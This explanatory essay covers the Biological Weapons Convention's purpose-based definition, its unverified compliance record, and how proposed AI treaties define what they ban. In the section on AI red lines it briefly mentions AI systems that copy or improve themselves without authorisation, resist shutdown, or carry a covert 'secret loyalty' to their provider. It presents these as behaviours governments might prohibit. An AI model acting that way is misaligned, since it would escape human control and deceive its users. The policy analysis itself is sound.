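# The Biological Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion as a design for AI treaties

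## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and why does it list no agents?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty in which states renounce biological weapons and toxin weapons, which use poisons of the kind that living things make. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It has 189 parties and was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Its fifteen articles together are barely half as long as one article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty on chemical arms, according to the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.

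None of the Convention's fifteen articles lists germs or poisons. Article I makes biological material lawful or unlawful according to its purpose, which others judge partly from its type and quantity. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, a name unrelated to "general-purpose AI". The rule is of some interest to anyone drafting an AI treaty because the drafters of 1971 had a similar problem. Biology was dual-use, meaning that the same materials served peaceful and hostile ends, and it was going to change in ways they could not foresee.

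### Article I, phrase by phrase

In the text that UNODA reproduces, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or the equipment for using them as weapons.

The BWC's phrase "never in any circumstances" closes a gap in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war but bound its parties only towards one another. A state that suffered a gas attack could therefore answer in kind, and the Protocol did not protect states outside it, colonies or insurgents (Zanders, 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Several governments wrote this right of retaliation into their ratifications as reservations, though most parties with reservations have since withdrawn them. Under the BWC, each party commits itself separately, so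 another state's violation does not release it.

The words "whatever their origin or method of production" mean that the convention treats an organism made in a laboratory the same as one found in nature. They matter especially for toxins, which chemists can synthesise. A synthetic toxin resembles a chemical weapon, so without this phrase a state might have argued that it belonged under some other treaty.

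The core of the article is its ban on agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Suppose a hospital supplier keeps enough of a toxin used in medicine for a few months of treatment. This stock is allowed because its purpose is medical, doctors use this type of toxin, and the amount fits the number of patients. Now suppose the same state keeps a thousand times as much in a military depot. The toxin still has a medical use, but no number of patients could account for the amount, so the state is in breach unless it can give another peaceful reason for the stock. A toxin with no peaceful use would be banned by type, in any quantity.

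Article I does not contain the word "intent", although commentators often call its definition "intent-based". The legal question is whether there is a justification for the type and quantity of an agent held, and an outsider could at least in principle check both type and quantity. But these facts settle only some cases. A small stock that a government secretly means for an assassination may look exactly like one for a clinic, and its legality then depends on a purpose that outsiders cannot see.

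Article I accepts "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" as justifications, where prophylactic means disease-preventing. Tuzmukhamedov takes the two named purposes to cover vaccines, antidotes, treatment, protective clothing and filtration systems. The treaty does not define "peaceful purposes", and its only other example is disease prevention, mentioned in Article X. The lack of a definition is most awkward for biodefence, because a laboratory that tests a vaccine against a weapon needs some of the agent in that weapon. Tuzmukhamedov reads the treaty as allowing research on defences, whether or not that research counts as peaceful. How much agent a defence programme may hold, and of what kinds, is still disputed.

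A separate paragraph applies a different test to hardware. It bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It makes no exception for small quantities or good reasons, so even a single bomb built to spread disease is banned. An ordinary crop sprayer is allowed because it wasn't designed for that purpose. The ban also extends beyond wars between states, because the drafters named "hostile purposes" as well as "armed conflict". Tuzmukhamedov reads the two terms together as covering civil wars and internal unrest that falls short of armed conflict.

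### Why the drafters chose purposes over a list

*Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, written for a British parliamentary inquiry, gives two reasons for the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose negotiators copied it from the BWC. Many chemicals have peaceful as well as military uses, so negotiators could ban only certain applications of them. A list would also have "locked the control regime into the technology of its birth-time", leaving later discoveries outside the ban.

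Diplomats had run into both difficulties half a century earlier. In 1920 the French delegate René Viviani told a League of Nations committee that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than with guns because of the gases' ingredients. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts how experts at the Washington naval conference of 1922 assessed the options. They held that states could not prohibit or supervise research into new gases. Nor could states restrict the manufacture of particular gases, because industry used several of them in growing amounts. Most of the experts also thought limits on quantity were impractical, and they rejected limits by kind of gas. They concluded that the only workable rule was to forbid gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians. The US delegation overrode them and obtained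 a general ban on use, but the treaty containing it never took effect.

The solution was to prohibit a purpose rather than specific substances. League experts worked this out over several years, and according to The Trench, the full criterion first appeared in the draft treaty put before the disarmament conference of 1932–34. A May 1969 memorandum, *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period Regarding the Prohibition*, quotes the wording. In May 1932 a special committee unanimously recommended banning the use "for the purpose of injuring an adversary" of all natural or synthetic noxious substances, whatever their state or method of use. The recommendation listed effects (toxic, asphyxiating, irritant and so on) but ended with a catch-all for anything able to harm the human or animal organism.

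That was still a rule about use in war. The conference then turned to preparations for such warfare. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) has separate chapters on defensive, offensive and police material, and the committee recommended that states remain free to make tear gas for their police. The same gas would therefore have been lawful for policing and unlawful for war. The draft on which the conference began work made the ban on gas subject to reciprocity but the ban on bacterial warfare unconditional, forty years before the Biological Weapons Convention used the words "never in any circumstances". The conference's General Commission accepted the article on chemical and bacterial warfare in May 1933, but the conference failed to produce a treaty.

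After the Second World War, governments spent years on failed plans for general disarmament, and then on talks that treated chemical and biological weapons together. On 10 July 1969 the British minister Fred Mulley tabled a draft convention on biological warfare alone. He told Parliament that it would ban the production and possession of agents as well as their use (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*), and that he expected faster progress by dealing with biological weapons first and chemical weapons later (Hansard, 1969). The final text derives from a Soviet redraft of March 1971, although another British minister, Joseph Godber, told Parliament that it covered much the same ground as the British draft (Hansard, 1971).

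On 5 August 1971 the United States and a group of seven states led by the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), preserved in the US diplomatic record by the Office of the Historian, already contains the test of types, quantities and peaceful justification but lacks three parts of the final Article I.

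| Wording in August 1971 | Wording in the final treaty | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A plain undertaking "not to" develop, produce and so on | "never in any circumstances" to do so | Rules out retaliation in kind |
| "agents or toxins", with no mention of where they come from | "whatever their origin or method of production" | Brings in synthetic material explicitly |
| "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | "protective" added | Names protection as a lawful purpose |

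The UN General Assembly approved the finished text on 16 December 1971, by 110 votes to none with one abstention. The negotiators therefore added the phrase about origin and method of production in the last four months before the vote. Much of the present argument about AI depends on that phrase.

### How the clause keeps pace with science

The parties still need a way to confirm what a broad clause covers. The BWC has an amendment procedure, but Tuzmukhamedov wrote in January 2021 that no party had ever proposed an amendment. The parties rely instead on review conferences, normally held every five years, at which Article XII requires them to take new scientific and technological developments into account. There they can agree by consensus on a final declaration that records how they understand each article, without changing the treaty's text. A small support unit keeps an updated compilation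 of these understandings.

In the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996), the parties declared that Article I covers agents and toxins "naturally or artificially created or altered, as well as their components". They said it applies to developments including genetic engineering and genome studies, and to agents that harm plants and animals as well as humans. A committee text from the BWC Seventh Review Conference in 2011 goes further, applying Article I to anything the life sciences produce and to developments in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". The parties repeated that formula in 2016, as the British minister Duncan (2017) reported to Parliament. Computer science is not a life science, so any claim that the parties have already accepted that Article I applies to AI has to rest on the phrase about other fields of science.

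The same method settled whether the treaty bans use. Article I does not list use among the banned acts, even though the British draft would have banned it outright. In 1996 the parties declared that any use of agents or toxins inconsistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I", and later conferences repeated this. The reading is easy to defend because a state can hardly use a weapon without first making, acquiring or keeping it, all of which the treaty bans. Tuzmukhamedov adds that the paragraph on hardware covers equipment "designed to use" the agents. The reading also matters in practice because, by his count, 38 BWC parties had never joined the Geneva Protocol, which expressly bans use.

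This arrangement is weak because it depends on consensus. On the last day of the Ninth Review Conference, in December 2022, the president dropped the political declaration and the article-by-article review because the parties could not agree on them. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) traces much of the division to Articles V and VI, on consultations and complaints, after Russia had made allegations about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. *What's Next?*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that leaving out the review might cause problems in later talks. Without that review, the latest agreed reading of Article I dates from 2016, well before the current generation of AI models. The parties' next chance to update it is the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. A working group has been negotiating a standing mechanism to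 follow science and technology before then, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress in August 2026 on how often such a body would report to the parties.

### AI-designed agents and the tools that design them

There is a strong case that the BWC covers pathogens designed with AI. Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that an activity's purpose decides its status under the convention, whatever technology is involved. An AI-designed pathogen is still a biological agent, so the ban applies if its makers have a hostile purpose. The paper makes the same argument about gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population) and mirror biology (still speculative organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The treaty's wording supports this reading, since it covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production",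 and design by software is hard to describe as anything other than one of these.

They extend the argument to automated laboratories and to language models that make weapons easier to build, but it covers less here than it seems to. Article I covers an agent that somebody produces with a model's help. The model itself is neither a biological agent nor a toxin. It also does not fit easily into the category of equipment "designed to use" agents, because a design tool helps create an agent rather than deliver it.

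Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, starts from that mismatch. He regards the 1972 definitions as strained now that a "weapon" may be a workflow of data, design tools, DNA synthesis and repeated experiment, with no single object that an inspector could point to. Much of the sensitive know-how travels as digital files, such as sequence data, protocols and scripts for automated laboratories. In his view, the treaty's language can cover a malicious product but not the steps that led to it. This slightly overstates the gap, because "develop" is one of the banned verbs, so a government that runs design software to make a weapon is arguably in breach before any organism exists. Article III also forbids parties to assist any state "in any way" in acquiring one. But both rules apply only to a weapons effort, so neither covers the case that worries people most, a capable design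 tool that its owners built for drug discovery and put online for anyone to download.

*Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025) proposes rewriting the treaty's definition, which it calls "pathogen-centric". The paragraph on hardware would include "digital systems, computer code" that enable the production or use of agents for hostile purposes, and the definition of an agent would cover harm to inanimate things, such as microbes that corrode pipelines. Not all of the paper's examples need the change. If an attacker hacks a DNA synthesiser so that it prints the code for a toxin, Article I already covers the toxin, however it was made. The corrosive microbe is less clear, because Article I does not say whom or what an agent must harm, but the 1996 declaration mentions only humans, animals and plants. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat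 spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) likewise argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty should cover materiel, along with agriculture and AI-enabled risks. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months, does fall outside the text, because it involved no biological agent. A ban wide enough to cover such an attack would be close to a general treaty on sabotage.

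The amended wording would still test for hostile purpose, so it would not cover the freely available drug-discovery tool either. Bijl and colleagues think redefinition is the wrong remedy in any case, though they concede that a broad definition invites disputes about what it covers. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, for example, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the BWC does not cover insects. Bijl and colleagues also concede that a state that suspects another of a hostile purpose has great difficulty proving it, and that the BWC provides no inspectors to help. They consider this the treaty's critical weakness.

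## Why has compliance with the ban never been verified?

Verification in arms control means agreed procedures for checking whether states keep a treaty, usually declarations that an international body checks by visiting sites. The main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have such procedures, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not. A party that suspects another of cheating can only consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, and neither formal procedure has ever produced an agreed finding.

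### Consultation, complaint and yearly reports

Article V commits the parties to consult one another about any problem in applying the treaty, and they have held two formal meetings under it. Cuba called the first in 1997 over its accusation that the United States had spread a crop pest. The officials who studied the evidence said they could not reach a definite conclusion because the matter was technically complex and too much time had passed. Russia called the second in 2022, alleging that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The American and Ukrainian governments replied that the laboratories did public-health work, and the meeting ended without agreement.

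Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach can take its evidence to the Security Council, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia was the first state to try this, in October 2022, when it asked for a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's fifteen members. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

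The accusation was weak. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treats Russia's claims about the laboratories as years of disinformation. But the procedure would handle a well-founded complaint little better, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an inquiry into itself or an ally. It also does little to help an innocent state clear its name, because there is no standing inspectorate for the state to call in. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but not a suspicion that a state is making or keeping them.

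The parties also exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. The reports are politically but not legally binding. By December 2025, a record 117 of the 189 parties had sent one for that year, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Most are not public. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites an official count in which 74 of 113 reporting states restricted access to theirs. Delegates in Geneva in August 2025 said the reports can encourage compliance but cannot be used to assess it, because they were not designed for that.

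### How much of this is the clause's fault?

Compliance has never been verified partly because the general-purpose criterion depends on purpose, which is hard to judge from outside. A team growing anthrax to test a vaccine and a team growing it for a bomb may use the same strains, equipment and skills. Fluegel reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason.

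Biological material is also hard to account for, and no treaty wording could change that. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare the amount of a substance entering a plant with the amount leaving it, and investigate any shortfall. *The WG6 halfway point and setting the scene for compliance and verification* (CBW Events, 2025) explains that this works badly in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. A vial that a state lawfully holds today can become a large stock within days. Quantity, one of the tests in Article I, is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it would be for plutonium.

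The treaty's lack of inspections was a political choice. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same test of purpose and has an inspectorate, so the test itself does not rule out inspections. In 1968 Britain told the disarmament talks in Geneva that verification in the usual sense was not possible for biological weapons. Britain's 1969 draft treaty would at least have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use, but the Soviet redraft dropped that provision.

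The United States thought verification mattered less for biological weapons than for other weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, before the treaty existed, and his advisers saw little military value in them for a country with nuclear arms. A government that already plans to give up a weapon loses little by signing a ban it cannot check, but only if other governments also see little value in the weapon.

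### The Soviet Union, Clear Vision and Iraq

The Soviet government signed the treaty in 1972 but did not comply with it. Instead, it enlarged its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which outwardly developed drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about the outbreak, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors presented this explanation to American scientists in 1988, and some of the Americans found it plausible.

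Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed, banned further work and acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Scientists who visited the city that year found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Russia then agreed to reciprocal visits with Britain and the United States, but it never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s.

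The meaning of Article I was never in doubt in this case, because anthrax made and stored as a weapon could have no peaceful purpose. Dual use gave Biopreparat its cover, but the larger failure was that no outsider had a right to enter the buildings and that the Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Security Council, could have vetoed any inquiry.

The main facts about the American project Clear Vision are public, but people still disagree about whether the convention allowed it. Between 1997 and 2000, the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, worked for the CIA on a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb made to release germs. Battelle tested how well the device would spread an agent, reportedly using harmless substitutes. *The New York Times* disclosed the project in September 2001. The US government had left it out of its yearly reports to the convention's other parties.

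American officials said the work was lawful because its purpose was defensive. They wanted to know what a Soviet weapon could do. Critics answer that Article I's separate ban on hardware has no exemption for protective work, and that Soviet engineers had designed the bomblet for hostile use. The government's best reply is that a test model built for a defensive study has a different purpose from the original. The wording somewhat favours the critics, but inspectors could hardly have settled the matter, because after finding a bomblet they would still have had to decide what "designed" means. Prompt disclosure would have helped more, because other governments could then have judged the programme's scale and asked for an explanation.

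In Iraq, inspectors were able to infer purpose from quantity. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave a special commission, UNSCOM, sweeping powers to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme. UNSCOM then traced its imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, and found that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes in 1988. The medium was supposedly for Iraqi hospitals, but they needed less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries, and the medium keeps for only a few years. Iraq said that the order was a mistake and that rioters had destroyed some of the stock, but inspectors still could not account for about 17 tonnes.

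In April 1995, UNSCOM reported that Iraq had imported more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals needed. In July, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, and in August, after a senior official defected, that it had loaded them into weapons. The medium was legal to buy and useful in any hospital, but it became evidence because inspectors could compare the amount with a known civilian need and show that Iraq's explanation did not fit.

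Inspectors used the method under favorable conditions that would be hard to repeat. Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors' powers came from the Security Council, not the BWC, which Iraq ratified only in 1991. Even so, they needed four years. A government that wanted a few kilograms of agent could hide its purchases within ordinary medical demand.

### Can verification be added afterwards?

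In 1991, the parties set up a committee of government experts, VEREX, to look for verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The experts had to consider how outsiders might tell whether a state was breaking Article I, and their mandate repeated that article's test of type and quantity.

VEREX examined 21 verification measures. Some need no access to a site, such as declarations, satellite surveillance and monitoring of scientific publications. Others do, including interviews, sampling, audits, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts judged the measures, alone and in combination, on their costs, the risk to commercial secrets, and whether they could distinguish banned from permitted work and resolve doubts about compliance.

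Their report of September 1993 concluded that some of the measures would help to strengthen the convention and could increase confidence "to varying degrees". This contradicted the idea that nothing useful was feasible, but it did not guarantee that inspectors would catch a determined cheat. Governments have not examined the technical questions as thoroughly since, according to CBW Events, even though the tools have improved. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, points to new open-source evidence and to microbial forensics, which traces where a germ came from, but still sees a gap between what is technically possible and what member states will accept.

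Negotiators spent 1995 to 2001 trying to turn the VEREX findings into a legally binding protocol. They disagreed about how far visits should go and about export controls. In March 2001 their chairman circulated a 210-page compromise that would have created an organisation to visit declared facilities regularly and investigate suspicious ones. In July the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would put American security and commercial interests at risk.

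Inspections could be both too weak and too intrusive, as the two objections claimed. Inspectors visiting an honest drug company might learn its trade secrets, while a dishonest government kept its weapons work at a site it had never declared. Critics of the American decision, including the biologist Matthew Meselson and the arms-control analyst Amy Smithson, replied that it undercut efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons and was inconsistent with Washington's own warnings about Iraq and other adversaries.

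Routine visits could also be useful in practice even if they never caught anyone in the act. CBW Events notes that the prospect of such visits gives governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate. A government that cheated would have to maintain a false declaration for years or hide whole facilities, and both are risky. How much visits would deter cheating is uncertain, because nobody has tried them under the BWC.

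The group worked by consensus, so American opposition was enough to end the talks. Several delegations had wanted to continue, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) observes that they could have done so without the consensus rule.

### The working group of 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. By August 2025 the delegates broadly agreed that a system should begin with national declarations to an international body, and that it should check laboratories, production plants and pathogen collections, among other things. CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025) records that they disagreed about what should happen after a state made its declaration. Some wanted to verify only the bans,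 such as Article I, while others also wanted to include the promises of scientific cooperation in Article X, which would extend the review from weapons to trade and aid.

The main proposal is for another working group to meet twenty days a year and examine possible measures. The treaty's support unit put the group's cost at about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the convention's budget. A few states, including some that had recently blocked agreement, insisted that the group decide everything by consensus.

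The parties had hoped to finish in 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of the treaty's entry into force. When the December session closed, delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half of it. Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation supported it, and Russia spoke more often than anyone. CBW Events left open whether Russia was being thorough or stalling. The annual meeting of all parties that followed lasted a single day because Russia blocked the agenda.

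Delegates made more progress in 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of August they had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. Borrowing language from Article I eased a dispute over what the verification talks might cover. Delegates still disagreed over the word "legally-binding", and this time the United States was among those questioning it, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). All these agreements lapse if the parties cannot accept the whole document. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without a deal.

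The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even if the group succeeds, that would not change soon, because the Tenth Review Conference would have to approve the recommendations in 2027 before the new group could start discussing measures. Delegates in December 2025 estimated that a new organisation for the convention was at least a decade away, even if negotiations on a legal agreement began at once.

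### Could AI do the checking?

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised people who remembered that the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and Fluegel urged other governments to use the political opening whatever they thought of the technology.

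The United States has offered little detail since. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes the event that American officials held in Geneva that December. They had not submitted a working paper on the plan. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He raised verification in his closing remarks but did not connect it to AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

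Georgetown Security Studies Review describes in more detail how software could read yearly reports in many languages and compare them with public budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. The software could then flag anomalies, such as a laboratory that abruptly stops publishing or a jump in orders for equipment used with dangerous pathogens. A human analyst would review each flag, and a government could raise the matter under Article V. Such a system might have flagged Iraq's growth medium if it had had the import records. Clear Vision is a harder case, because more data would not settle a dispute about what a defensive purpose permits.

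Access to data is the main limit. About two-thirds of the yearly reports are restricted, so a system trained on public material would examine the most open countries hardest and overlook the secretive ones. A hostile government could also feed it false information. The parties would have to decide who runs it, which is awkward because one of the states it would check proposed it. CBW Events doubts that governments would trust the system's conclusions when nobody can see how it reached them, and asks whether training it on classified material might leak secrets.

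The Georgetown article therefore recommends starting small, with a one-year voluntary trial in which the software would use the available reports and public data to find leads but would not judge whether states are complying. Even this could meet resistance, since some delegations objected in August 2025 to any use of open sources in verification.

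## How do proposed AI treaties define what they ban?

Researchers and campaigners have written several draft treaties on AI, and none of those compared below copies Article I's formula of types, quantities and peaceful justification. Some texts on related subjects, such as cyber weapons and lasers, define a weapon by its purpose. The drafts on the most powerful AI systems mostly ban a system regardless of its makers' purpose.

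### Who has proposed a purpose test?

Borkar and colleagues come closest to explicitly proposing the general-purpose criterion for AI, and they list it among the BWC's strengths. But they want to amend the BWC itself, which would leave most AI outside the treaty. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, starts from AI instead and examines what a new agreement would have to add to the BWC. It suggests two forms for that agreement, one of which is a general commitment that negotiators could word as a test of purpose.

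Writers on cyber weapons rely more heavily on the user's purpose, because the same code can serve an attacker or a security tester. Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney, whose approach Reinhold and Reuter (2021) summarise, consider only the attacker's intent and choice of targets, not the technical features of the malicious code. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains that a definition cannot rest on harmful effects alone, because a gun exists to harm people and objects but can serve a good purpose when the police use it.

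*The Regulation of Cyber Weapons* (Tsagourias and Biggio, 2022) defines cyber weapons by both purpose and effects, as devices or software "designed, used or intended to be used" to kill, injure or incapacitate people, or to destroy, capture, neutralise or incapacitate objects. The definition resembles Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention but reverses its default. Article I bars a state from holding a biological agent unless a peaceful purpose justifies it, whereas the cyber definition covers software only if someone designs it, uses it or intends to use it for harm.

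The three verbs come from the Tallinn Manual, a statement by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. Tsagourias and Biggio widened the list of harms because they thought the manual focused too narrowly on physical damage. By their reading, the manual's definition covers Stuxnet, which wrecked machinery at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, but not Shamoon, which deleted data from more than 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

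They wrote their definition of a cyber weapon for the legal reviews that states carry out before adopting a new weapon, and they doubt that it would suit an arms-control treaty. Malware usually has one part that spreads it, another that exploits a flaw in the target, and a payload that does the damage. A treaty might work better if it limited only the payload. Governments would also struggle to exchange information about the cyber weapons they hold, because such a weapon stops working once defenders have seen its code.

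### Blinding lasers

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, already in force, uses a test of this kind. States added it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1995, and it prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The test closely resembles the one in the BWC's paragraph on hardware, which also depends on what engineers designed a device to do.

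The protocol's drafters anticipated that a state might defend a blinding laser by pointing to another military use, so the ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. It does not cover a laser rangefinder that happens to injure a soldier's eyes, because the rangefinder was not designed to do that. An investigator could look for evidence of a weapon's design purpose in specifications and test records, which is easier than establishing what a government intends.

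The protocol bans fewer activities than Article I. It covers using the weapons and transferring them to others, but not developing or keeping them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the protocol as a precedent for acting early against a dangerous technology. It could not copy the protocol's wording, which does not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident, because preventing an accident is one of its main aims.

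### Autonomous weapons: regulating conduct

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly focus on how much control people keep over an attack, not on its purpose. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* proposes a treaty that would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data. A weapon would not be illegal just because the treaty covered it. States would have a general duty to keep "meaningful human control over the use of force", and they could not develop, produce or use systems that by their nature operate without it.

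The general duty regulates conduct, so it can cover a weapon that is lawful in one operation and unlawful in another. Human Rights Watch also supports regulating conduct because modern armies spread the choice of a target across many people and several pieces of software, and a rule about conduct can cover algorithms at every stage, including those outside the weapon itself. Governments use different terms for the human role, but according to Human Rights Watch, virtually all agree that humans must have one.

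In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) expects such a treaty to take a "two tier approach", with a ban on unacceptable systems and rules for the rest. The ICRC calls for the same division in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025). Part of its case concerns the purpose of the target rather than of the weapon. Under the laws of war, an ordinary building can become a lawful target because of its purpose or use, for example when troops move into a school. The ICRC (2026) points out that this depends on subtle facts about the situation, which a weapon working from a general target profile handles badly.

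ICRAC (2018), a committee of experts that campaigns for robot arms control, also uses purpose to define an exemption. It would allow some strictly defensive systems under human supervision, such as those that intercept missiles aimed at inhabited places, but only where human safety is at stake and people could not react in time. For all other systems, ICRAC suggests that armed forces keep a record of each engagement and show it to a treaty organisation when there is enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. These records would be direct evidence of how an attack happened, and the BWC has no means of collecting comparable evidence about a stock of germs.

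### Red lines: a list of uses and behaviours

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. More than 300 prominent figures signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The organisers want a future treaty to contain "a clear list of prohibitions", and they offer examples without endorsing any particular set.

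The organisers give examples of both uses and behaviours that would be banned. The uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, mass surveillance and systems that pass themselves off as human. The behaviours, which they explain as what AI systems can do, include copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation. Another proposed rule would forbid developing any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

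The headings overlap, since the proposed rule on persuasion requires both a capability and a use. It applies to systems that persuade better than human experts and that somebody uses to manipulate large populations. The rule on weapons of mass destruction would forbid deploying AI systems that "facilitate" the development of these weapons, and it does not mention the developer's purpose. Read literally, it could cover the drug-discovery tool that Article I does not prohibit, if the tool also helps people design pathogens.

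A list of banned uses would go out of date more slowly than a list of banned germs, which the BWC's drafters avoided writing, because a rule against AI control of nuclear launches would still apply to future models. However, it can miss new kinds of misuse.

Supporters have since tried to define the lines more exactly. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Some of the ideas they discussed concern a system's properties, such as an outright ban on models that update their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) while running. Others come closer to defining a ban by purpose. For example, participants thought one mark of unacceptable manipulation was a "secret loyalty", meaning someone has covertly designed an AI system to serve its provider or operator instead of its user.

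They did not agree on where to draw the lines. They struggled to say how much manipulation is "material", and some objected that any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary, since developers already use AI to improve AI and the process has no natural break. For some capabilities they suggested uplift studies, which compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI and what the AI achieves alone. Such a study could show that a model had passed an agreed level of capability, but governments would still have to choose the level.

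### Superintelligence: capability and computing power

The draft treaties on superintelligence use a numerical threshold to define what they ban. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would ban AI systems developed with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), a limit it calls the "Moratorium Threshold". Developers of systems between 10²¹ FLOP and that limit would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits.

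A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence "for civilian or military purposes". Article I exempts peaceful work, but this clause expressly does not, so a laboratory that built a superintelligence to cure cancer would be in breach. The cap also applies regardless of purpose, and it covers possession and use as well as development. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so a state that adopted the 2023 text unchanged would have to stop using them.

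Miotti's draft calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" for dangerous capability and says they will probably need revision as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap. A planned international agency would also adjust the thresholds, and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build systems above the cap.

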